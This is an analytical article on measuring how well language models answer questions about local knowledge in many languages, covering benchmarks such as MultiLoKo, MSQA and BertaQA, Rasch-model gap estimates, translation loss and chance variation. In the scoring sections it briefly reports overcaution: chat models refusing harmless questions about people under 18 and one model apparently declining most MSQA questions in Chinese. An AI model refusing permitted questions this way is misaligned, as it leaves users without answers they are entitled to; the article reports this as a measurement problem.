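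The order of the languages from easiest to hardest changed little when the questions were asked in English, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two orders. A model's proficiency in English is the same for every set of questions, so the order should have changed a lot if proficiency explained most of the differences between languages. A few languages did move far. Bengali went from 26th easiest to fourth and Hindi from 14th to fifth, while Russian fell from seventh to 21st. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that proficiency may be the larger problem for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. Most of the other languages stayed within a few places, so their low scores probably have more to do with the questions, either because they are harder or because the models know less about those topics.

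### When two effects cancel out

MTE combines two effects that can work in opposite directions: a model may read English better but recall local facts more easily in the local language. If these effects cancel out, MTE is zero and the developer can't detect either one from it.

This may be why earlier studies disagree. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) varied the query language and the culture separately. The selected models answered questions about a culture better in its own language than in English. *MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) also found that results in 13 languages depended on both the training data and whether the language matched the culture. Other studies found that translating questions into English works as well or better, especially for low-resource languages.

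Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in June 2026. They tested 79 models in 13 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, French, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Nepali, Persian, Polish and Telugu. Each model answered both local and culturally agnostic questions in the local language and in English. The agnostic questions should show how much a model loses through weaker proficiency alone, because facts such as the boiling point of water should be equally accessible in every language. Subtracting that loss from the result on the local questions should leave the effect of access.

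The 2,058 agnostic questions came from Global-MMLU. The local questions came from national exam sets such as CMMLU, KMMLU and GreekMMLU, or from INCLUDE for languages without a suitable exam set. The number of local questions ranged from 73 in Japanese to 1,000 each in Chinese, Hindi and Korean.

### The Rasch model and the three gaps

Zhang and colleagues didn't subtract percentages, because a percentage point means different things at different levels. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 55% has removed only a tenth of them. They used the Rasch model, which comes from research on exams for people. It gives each examinee an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference:

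P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and when it is one unit lower, 27%. The same equation can be written with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Each language model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question type and query language. A question keeps the same difficulty in both languages. When one subtracts a model's log-odds in English from its log-odds in Greek on the same question, b therefore cancels out, and only the difference in ability is left. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely. The three gaps are:

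LocalGap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)

GlobalGap = θ(agnostic questions, local language) − θ(agnostic questions, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

LocalGap is MTE on a log-odds scale. A positive KnowledgeGap means that the model does better on local questions in the local language than its general proficiency would predict.

The statistical model makes little difference, because its ability estimates had an average correlation of 0.996 with plain accuracy within each set of questions. The estimates also don't distinguish between local questions being harder than agnostic ones and language models being weaker on them, because the two sets share no questions and abilities are estimated separately for each. This doesn't affect the three gaps, since each starts from a difference within a single set. But the assumption that questions are equally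 difficult in both languages matters a great deal, because anything lost in translation then counts as a lack of ability.

### The results in 13 languages

Models always did better in English on the agnostic questions. The average GlobalGap was −0.79, so a question with an 80% chance of being answered correctly in English has about a 64% chance in the local language. Even in Chinese and French, the gap was −0.44 and −0.37.

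Results on the local questions were mixed. The local language had a clear advantage in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), but most other languages were close to zero or negative. After the subtraction, the local language came out ahead in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The table groups the languages by how much text exists in them:

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
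|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

The disadvantage on agnostic questions is smaller for languages with more text, but KnowledgeGap shows no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues infer that the local language gives better access to local facts almost everywhere, and that weak proficiency often hides this advantage. Four commercial models, GPT-5.4, its mini version, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the smallest disadvantage on agnostic questions. In most cases, their raw scores on local questions were also higher in the local language.

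A model's origin made a difference too. Six Chinese models had an average KnowledgeGap of +1.44 in Chinese, compared with +0.74 for all other models. Two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged +1.25 in Arabic, compared with +0.65 for the others, and three French models averaged +1.05 in French, compared with +0.75. Two models built for European languages in general had no such lead in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek.

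Zhang and colleagues also tested five models with further training for one language. The last column compares each with the average of the general models in the same language:

| Adapted model | Language | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap | KnowledgeGap against general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Krikri 8B | Greek | −0.44 | +0.39 | +0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B | Greek | −0.47 | +0.48 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
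| Bielik-Minitron 7B | Polish | −0.41 | +0.75 | +1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | −0.55 | +0.14 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | Arabic | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.54 | −0.16 |

All five models did better on local questions in the local language than in English, and all had a smaller disadvantage than the general models on agnostic questions. The Greek and Polish models also had a larger KnowledgeGap, but the Persian and Arabic ones did not. Further training on a language seems to reliably improve proficiency, but it seems to improve access to local facts only sometimes. There were only one or two models per language, so the difference could also come from how each team chose its training text.

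### Translation loss can look like an advantage

In the invented Swedish scores from the discussion of MultiLoKo, the model scored three points lower in Swedish than in English on Swedish topics (30% against 33%) and ten points lower on topics local to English speakers (40% against 50%). Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −3 − (−10) = +7 points, or −0.14 − (−0.41) = +0.27 in log-odds. The subtraction makes Swedish appear to give better access to Swedish facts, although the model answered more of those questions correctly in English.

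Part of the seven points could come from an advantage of English for American facts, which agnostic questions would avoid, but translation errors remain a problem. If they again lowered each translated score by three points, perfect translations would have given 36 instead of 33 and 43 instead of 40. The subtraction would then give (30 − 36) − (43 − 50) = +1 point, or +0.01 in log-odds, so nearly all of the advantage would have come from translation errors.

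Zhang and colleagues' design has the same weakness. Translators put the local questions into English and the agnostic questions from English into the local language. Errors in either set increase KnowledgeGap, because mistranslated local questions lower the English score and raise LocalGap, while mistranslated agnostic questions lower the local-language score and make GlobalGap more negative.

The researchers took precautions with the first direction. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions, native speakers rated every translation as poor, acceptable or good, and the researchers kept only the questions with a good translation. In Nepali, 7% of translations were poor, compared with 5% in Persian, 4% in Japanese and lower shares in the other languages. The prompt also named the country, which makes a model less likely to answer about the wrong place. *Language Models Entangle Language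 and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) found that the query language changes which cultural context a model assumes, and that this affects the quality of its answer.

Nobody in the study rated the translations out of English, which matter more. Averaged over the 13 languages, LocalGap is about −0.04 and GlobalGap is −0.79, so the average KnowledgeGap of about +0.75 is almost entirely GlobalGap with its sign reversed. GlobalGap depends on Global-MMLU's translations, many of which are unedited Google Translate output. Even in the professional translations, which come from MMMLU, Yeom and colleagues found that the options no longer matched the English in about one in six of the question versions they read.

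If faults like these left a model guessing on one question in six, a model that scored 80% in English would score about 71% in the local language, even if it read that language perfectly. In log-odds, that is a gap of −0.50, more than half the average GlobalGap. The audit by Yeom and colleagues was small, and a model can still answer some faulty questions, so the real effect is probably smaller, though unlikely to be zero.

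Translation can't easily explain the differences between models, because every model answered the same translated questions. The larger KnowledgeGap of Chinese models in Chinese is therefore better evidence than the 98% figure. The positive LocalGap of the commercial models is also fairly convincing, since it depends only on translations that native speakers checked.

### Harder questions leave less to lose

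KnowledgeGap can also be positive when the translations are perfect and the model recalls each fact equally well in both languages. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the agnostic questions and 40% of the local ones, in both languages. It understands every question in English but only four in five in Greek, and it guesses among four options whenever it doesn't understand the question or doesn't know the answer.

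| Questions | Score in Greek | Score in English | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 73% | 85% | −0.74 |
| Local | 49% | 55% | −0.24 |

Misreading a question doesn't lower the score if the model didn't know the answer anyway, so poor Greek lowers the score less on the local questions. KnowledgeGap is −0.24 − (−0.74) = +0.50. Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set, which removes those that were mostly guessing but would not remove this model.

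How much misreading affects the real results depends on how many local answers the models knew. Misreading can't produce a positive LocalGap, because it never helps. Where models did better on local questions in the local language, as in Chinese and French, either that language gave them better access to what they knew or the English translation lost information.

### Tests with all translations in one direction

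A better control would use agnostic questions that people wrote in the local language, and have the same translator translate both these and the local questions into English. Translation loss would then lower the English score on both sets, and most of it would cancel out in the subtraction. Greek and Korean exam collections already contain plenty of suitable questions in physics and mathematics.

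Two older benchmarks have roughly this design. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024), in *BertaQA*, collected 4,756 trivia questions in Basque, each with three options. About half concern the Basque Country, such as where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born. The rest are of general interest, such as who wrote the James Bond soundtrack. Professional translators put both halves into English. The last column applies the subtraction to some of the published scores:

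| Model | Local, in Basque | Local, in English | General, in Basque | General, in English | Subtraction, points (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.5 | 72.2 | 89.2 | 91.7 | −0.2 (+0.16) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.3 | 71.9 | 90.9 | 91.9 | +0.4 (+0.09) |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 64.3 | +20.6 (+0.84) |

The average advantage across the 20 general models in the study is +9.4 points, but that figure is misleading. Llama 2 7B has the largest advantage in the table, even though its Basque scores were close to the 33% expected from guessing. Its score could fall 27 points on the general questions before reaching that level, but only seven on the local ones. For the two strongest models, which read Basque well, the advantage almost disappears.

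These results suggest that Zhang and colleagues' average of +0.75 is too high, though they can't show by how much. They cover only one language, Basque, and models from early 2024, and those models may have learned much of what they knew about the Basque Country from Spanish or English.

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence for an advantage of the local language. It has 2,147 open questions in nine languages, including Arabic, Korean, Thai and Hungarian. The general questions come from Wikipedia topics with articles in many languages, and the local ones from topics with an article in only one. GPT-4o translated both kinds into English. Most models did better on the general questions in English than in the original languages, but worse on the local ones.

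Neither poor reading alone nor an equal translation loss on both sets could cause this reversal. But translation may hurt local questions more, because they contain names that have no established English form. In BertaQA, Etxaniz and colleagues also used an older machine translation system to put the Basque questions into English. With these translations, their Basque-trained model scored 16 points lower on the local questions and eight points lower on the general ones than it did with the professional translations. GPT-4o is a better translator, but it may still translate a question about a small Vietnamese commune less accurately than one about the Nile.

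### Facts that the models had not learned

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often do worse in a local language because of limited proficiency, and that the knowledge is largely in the model. KnowledgeGap can't establish that the knowledge is there, because it compares two languages. A model that recalled 5% of local facts in English and slightly more in Greek could have a large KnowledgeGap and still lack nearly all of those facts.

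BertaQA provides direct evidence of missing facts. Etxaniz and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with a version that had further training on Basque text, mostly from news and other websites:

| Questions | Query language | Llama 2 70B | After training on Basque text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | English | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| Local | Basque | 37.4 | 64.8 |
| General | English | 77.7 | 73.6 |
| General | Basque | 54.2 | 72.2 |

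After training on Basque news, the model gained 13 points on local questions in English, even though its score on general questions in English fell. The training can't have improved its English, so it had evidently learned facts from the Basque text that it previously lacked or couldn't recall. It also gained 18 points on general questions in Basque, which shows that its Basque improved too. On local questions in Basque, where both improvements help, it gained 27 points. The original model therefore lacked both local knowledge and ability in Basque, to a roughly similar degree.

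After the training, the model also scored 2.2 points higher in Basque than in English on local questions, and 1.4 points lower on general questions. Better access would produce this pattern, but these differences are far smaller than the gain from learning new facts.

Two models that handle a language equally well can also differ widely in local knowledge. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same F-score on general questions in Chinese (95.3 and 96.9), but on local questions GPT-4o scored 24.0 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.4. GPT-4o's Chinese was good enough for the general questions, so weak language ability is a poor explanation for its low local score. In Korean, the models were again equal on general questions, but GPT-4o was ahead on local ones, 38.4 to 25.3. The test had only 96 local questions in Chinese and 84 in Korean, so the Korean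 lead could partly be luck.

MSQA's questions are more obscure, and when Chen and colleagues translated them into English, the score rose only from 21.1 to 25.5. So weak language ability lowered the score somewhat, but the models still missed about three quarters of the possible score in English. Because this test has no agnostic questions, it can't show whether the models' better reading of English outweighed their better access to knowledge in the local language.

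Chen and colleagues don't name the models behind these figures, and 21.1 is lower than any model's score in their main results. In their related experiment with web search, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.5%, compared with 39% in the main test. The side experiments apparently used a different selection of questions or stricter scoring, so the gain of 4.4 points may not apply to the leading models.

Chen and colleagues also searched for English sources that directly answer the 913 questions written in other languages, and found one for only 43 (4.7%). If that is close to the true share, a score of 25.5 in English means that models often answer in English from facts they learned in another language. The researchers acknowledge that their search could have missed sources. A book or a paywalled article may also be in the training data but hard to find online. Even so, a developer who wants a model to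 know these facts will probably have to train it on local text, because English text rarely contains them.

For questions that a model gets wrong in both languages, researchers could use the text-completion test of Calderon and colleagues in the original language. MultiLoKo would suit this test because its public questions come with their Wikipedia passages. A correct continuation would suggest that the model had stored the fact but couldn't recall it when asked, while a wrong one would suggest that it needs more text about the place.

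## Can languages be compared when their questions differ?

GPT-4o scored 48.8 points higher in its best MultiLoKo language than in its worst. Because MultiLoKo uses different questions in each language, the gap may exist because the questions are harder in some languages. A developer therefore can't conclude from the gap alone that the model serves some users far worse than others. This is the main drawback of local sourcing, and collecting more questions in the same way doesn't reduce it.

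The Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, shows why. Suppose a model answers 50% of a Korean set and 27% of a Swahili set correctly, and all the questions within a set are equally difficult. Two explanations fit these scores exactly:

| Explanation | Ability in Korean | Difficulty in Korean | Ability in Swahili | Difficulty in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
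| The model is weaker in Swahili | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The Swahili questions are harder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In both rows, ability minus difficulty is 0 in Korean, which gives 50%, and −1 in Swahili, which gives 27%. Any mixture of the two explanations fits equally well, because adding the same number c to ability and difficulty changes nothing:

(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

If every model's ability in Swahili and the difficulty of every Swahili question rose by the same amount, all the expected scores would stay the same. Testing more models therefore wouldn't help separate ability from difficulty.

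Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) explains that fitting such a model to a single test requires a restriction, such as setting the average difficulty to zero. Abilities from two separate tests are then like heights measured from two different floors. To put them on one scale, researchers need the tests to share questions or examinees.

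Chen and colleagues suggest that later versions of MSQA could estimate difficulty with item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model. This would rank the questions within each language more accurately by difficulty, but separate estimates for Thai and Japanese still wouldn't show which set is harder. The same language models answer both sets, but their scores could link the two sets of estimates only if each model's ability were the same in both languages, which is what the developer wants to find out.

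### Signs of uneven difficulty

Tagalog had the second-highest average score across 11 models among MultiLoKo's 31 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked simpler questions, but haven't analysed the questions to check. Otherwise, the ranking roughly follows how much text exists in each language. French, English and Spanish have some of the highest scores, and Persian, Khmer and Malay have some of the lowest.

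Malay looks much better on MSQA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher in Malay than overall. It is newer than any model Hupkes and Bogoychev tested, and its Malay may have improved more than its other languages. But the two sets also contain very different kinds of Malay questions, and either set could be unusually easy or hard in Malay.

Chen and colleagues say that models score well in Thai and Portuguese partly because the questions in those languages are easier. Eight models averaged 54.7 on MSQA's easy and medium questions and 38.9 on its hard ones. At those averages, a model that was equally good in two languages would score about six points lower in the one where 60% of the questions were hard than in the one where 20% were.

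Researchers who correct for this by comparing only questions with the same difficulty label would miss part of the weakness that the test is supposed to find. The labels depend partly on how well models did, because annotators could relabel a question as easier when test models kept getting it right. If models know little about Japan, more Japanese questions will end up labeled "hard" and be compared only with hard questions in other languages.

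OpenAI writes that "IndQA is not a language leaderboard", because the questions differ between languages, and advises against using the scores to compare a model's ability across languages. It still publishes the results by language, and many readers will probably rank the languages anyway.

### How large a gap arises by chance

A model's scores would differ between languages even if it were equally good in all of them and every question set were equally hard, because each set is a small sample of the questions people could have written. For a model that gets 35% of 250 questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 250) = 0.030, or three percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or ±6 points.

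Luck affects the gap more than a single score, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of 31 scores. On average, the highest and lowest of 31 random draws from a normal distribution are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a model that was equally good in all 31 languages would have an average gap of about 12 points by chance, and a gap of more than 16 points about one time in 20.

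The gaps of the three best models on MultiLoKo were much larger. The last column shows the standard deviation of each model's 31 scores, worked out from the margins of error that Hupkes and Bogoychev report:

| Model | Average score | Gap | Standard deviation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
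| Chance alone | 35 | 12 | 3.0 |

Chance accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variance in scores between languages, so most of the differences would show up again if the same writers wrote new questions. But the differences could still come from some languages having easier questions, since writers who ask simple questions in Tagalog would probably do so again.

The gap is also a poor way to compare models. Llama 3.1 405B has a larger gap than Gemini 2.0 Flash but a smaller standard deviation, so the choice of measure determines which model appears more even across languages. The standard deviation is better because it uses all 31 scores instead of only two.

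The gap between a model's highest and lowest language scores also tends to grow with the number of languages tested, so gaps from different benchmarks aren't comparable. MSQA has only 11 languages, which should make its gaps smaller, but each score is less certain because there are only about 97 questions per language. Based on the margin of error that Chen and colleagues report for the whole test, a model that was equally good in all 11 languages would show a gap of about 13 points by chance. GPT-5.5's gap was 22 points.

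Models with low scores have small gaps because their scores can't fall much further. The chat version of Qwen2.5 72B had a gap of only eight points on MultiLoKo, but its average score was only 2.5. The average gap across all the models was 37 points on the public questions and 34 on the hidden ones, which are harder. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore recommend considering the gap and the average score together.

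### When scoring differs between languages

Some differences between languages come from the scoring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8 on MultiLoKo's English questions because it did not answer in the required format. The reported gap of 47.6 points between the model's best and worst languages is therefore hard to interpret, since the worst may well be English.

A bare word can sound impolite in Japanese, so chat models often added "desu", roughly "it is", which made correct answers fail exact match. Hupkes and Bogoychev removed the word before scoring. They also found that their program didn't strip Urdu punctuation, which had lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini in particular. Chat models sometimes answered in full sentences, more often in some languages than in others, and sometimes refused harmless questions about people under 18.

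The researchers found some of these faults only because a score was unexpectedly low. A similar fault in Khmer would be easier to miss because low scores are expected there. Using a model to grade answers avoids most such failures, and Gemini's grading on MSQA was accurate enough that its errors could change a language's score by only a few points. Hupkes and Bogoychev considered grading models for MultiLoKo but found that exact match gave the clearest and least biased results.

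Differences in how often a model declines to answer are harder to deal with. Claude Opus 4.7's F-score of 11.3 in Chinese on MSQA probably comes from declined questions. Chen and colleagues don't say how often it declined in each language, but its other scores make a rough check possible. If a is the share of questions that the model attempts and r is the share of those attempts that are right, the F-score is:

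F = 2ar / (1 + a)

Over all languages, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 64.5% of the questions it attempted. If it was equally accurate in Chinese, the share of Chinese questions it attempted was a = 0.113 / (2 × 0.645 − 0.113) = 0.096, so it declined about 90% of them. By the same calculation, it declined about 85% in Thai and 69% in Russian. Over all 11 languages, the estimates imply that it declined about 39% of the questions, close to the reported 38.8%.

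The assumption can't be exactly right, because the model's French F-score of 68.9 is possible only if more than 64.5% of its French attempts were right. Still, the close match supports the explanation. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for each language would show whether the explanation is correct.

### A shared core of questions

People who write exams in several languages have long faced the same problem, and *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments* (Badham, Oliveri and Sireci, 2025) reviews how they deal with it. Most international school tests, such as PISA, use translated questions. The International Baccalaureate writes its literature exams separately in each language, which avoids translation errors but leaves fewer statistical methods for comparing the results.

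The makers of Israel's university entrance test translate the mathematics questions from Hebrew into five languages, but they write vocabulary and analogy questions separately for each language because these don't translate well. They use translated questions to link scores between Hebrew and each of the other languages, after checking that the questions' difficulty follows a similar pattern in both.

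A benchmark could do the same. Suppose the model that scored 50% on the Korean set and 27% on the Swahili set also answers a shared core of questions, and gets 60% right in Korean and 50% in Swahili. In log-odds, its Swahili score is 0.41 lower than its Korean score on the shared core and 1.0 lower on the local questions. A researcher could then attribute 0.41 of the local difference to the model's weaker ability in Swahili and the remaining 0.59 to harder Swahili questions.

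Shared questions can be used to compare languages only if they are equally hard in both, and translation often changes their difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 small models on two translated benchmarks. They aligned the languages using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, then checked whether each of the other questions was harder or easier in translation than in English.

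On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, were significantly harder or easier in another language. For Global-MMLU the figure was 31.8%, but for Swahili it was 69%. Across all the questions checked, the difference in difficulty changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points on average.

These shifts matter less if some questions become easier and others harder, because they partly cancel out. Badham and colleagues say most studies of human tests find this. They also warn that the checks can miss a bias that affects every question. If translation into Swahili made every shared question somewhat harder, the questions would keep the same order of difficulty, and the researcher would mistake the lower scores for a lack of ability.

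The method also assumes that a model's ability on the shared questions carries over to the local ones. A model could be good at chemistry in Swahili and know little about Tanzania. The 0.59 in the example would then come from missing local knowledge, but the researcher would attribute it to harder questions. MultiLoKo already has a shared core, since translators put its English questions into the other 30 languages. But those questions are about topics local to English speakers, so the scores don't show how much a model should know about Cambodia.

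Choosing better shared questions may not solve this. Dhar and colleagues found that the order of difficulty was more consistent between languages in science and medicine (0.65, where 1 is the same order in every language) than in other subjects (0.56). So the questions that link languages most reliably are often those least related to local knowledge. Even in tests for people, the link can be weak. Badham and colleagues cite a study of the Israeli test in which linking two languages produced about ten times as much error as linking two versions in the same language.

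### Human scores in each language

A benchmark maker could also give the questions to people who live where the language is spoken. If people find the Swahili questions harder too, that suggests the language model's lower Swahili score is partly due to harder questions. Under the Rasch model, subtracting people's log-odds of a correct answer from the language model's cancels the questions' difficulty and leaves only the difference between the language model's ability and theirs.

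The benchmark of regional Chinese expressions includes scores for both models and people, so we can roughly estimate how much of the models' difference between regions comes from harder questions. In log-odds, the models' average was 1.22 lower on the questions from Singapore than on those from Taiwan, while people's average was 0.26 lower. If the people in both places knew their own expressions equally well, harder questions would explain only about a fifth of the models' difference.

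It is difficult to check whether groups of people who speak different languages are comparable. Swedish students and Khmer speakers recruited online may differ in education, age and interest in quizzes. Badham and colleagues report that test makers have rarely linked tests in different languages by matching groups of people, because it is hard to find characteristics that mean the same thing in every country. Bilingual people could take both tests, but few people are equally good at two languages, and those who are may not be typical speakers of either.

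Human scores are useful even if the groups of people tested aren't perfectly matched. "The model knows less about Cambodia than a typical Cambodian student" is a clear finding that doesn't depend on how hard the Swedish questions are. MultiLoKo has no such scores, because the people who checked its answers could see the Wikipedia passage. Having 20 people in each of its 31 languages answer that language's 250 public questions from memory would require 155,000 answers.

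Having experts judge difficulty is cheaper. Badham and colleagues describe panels that set pass marks for English and French reading and writing tests, and the resulting pass rates differed by about 1% to 6%. They consider this the weakest way to link tests. MSQA's organisers held regular meetings to apply the same standards in every language, but the Japanese questions still turned out harder. Expert panels for a local knowledge benchmark would need to compare questions across languages, perhaps in English translation, and judge how many adults in each country would know the answer.

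### Asking everything in English

Hupkes and Bogoychev checked the difficulty of MultiLoKo's local questions by using their English translations, so that differences in how well a model reads Tagalog or Khmer would not affect the scores. Tagalog remained one of the seven easiest languages, so its high score is probably not mainly due to how well the models read Tagalog. This fits the suspicion that the Tagalog questions are simple.

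Another possible explanation is that models were trained on a lot of English text about the Philippines, where English is an official language. Asking the questions in English can't show whether they are easy or their topics are well covered in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' assumption that a question is equally hard in every language doesn't help either, because the Tagalog and Khmer questions are different.

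The two checks that MultiLoKo allows also give very similar results. The original ranking of the languages correlates at 0.79 with the ranking when the local questions are all in English, and at 0.78 with the ranking when the English questions are translated into every language. The first result could be evidence that the questions cause most of the differences, and the second that language ability does. Both probably contribute, because when a language has little text online, models tend to read it less well and to know less about the places where people speak it.

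### Comparing models within a language

None of these corrections is necessary to compare two models in the same language. Both answer the same questions, so the difficulty cancels out.

Differences between models can also be compared across languages. The table shows the MSQA scores of three models in French and Japanese. The last two columns give each model's distance behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in log-odds, treating the F-scores as if they were shares of right answers:

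| Model | French | Japanese | Behind Gemini in French | Behind Gemini in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7 | 52.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.8 | 35.5 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 2.00 | 2.28 |

All three models score 24 to 32 points lower in Japanese than in French, but the gaps between them barely change. So there is little sign that Claude Opus 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5 has a particular weakness in Japanese that Gemini lacks. Either the Japanese questions are harder, or all three models know less about Japan than about the French-speaking world.

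A developer deciding which language to improve could therefore compare its model with the best available one in each language. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by almost 19 points in Malay, so OpenAI can tell that a gain of that size is possible on those questions, however hard they are. But if every model does badly in a language, this comparison will show little room for improvement, even though speakers of that language may be the worst served. To find those languages, developers would need scores from people who speak them.
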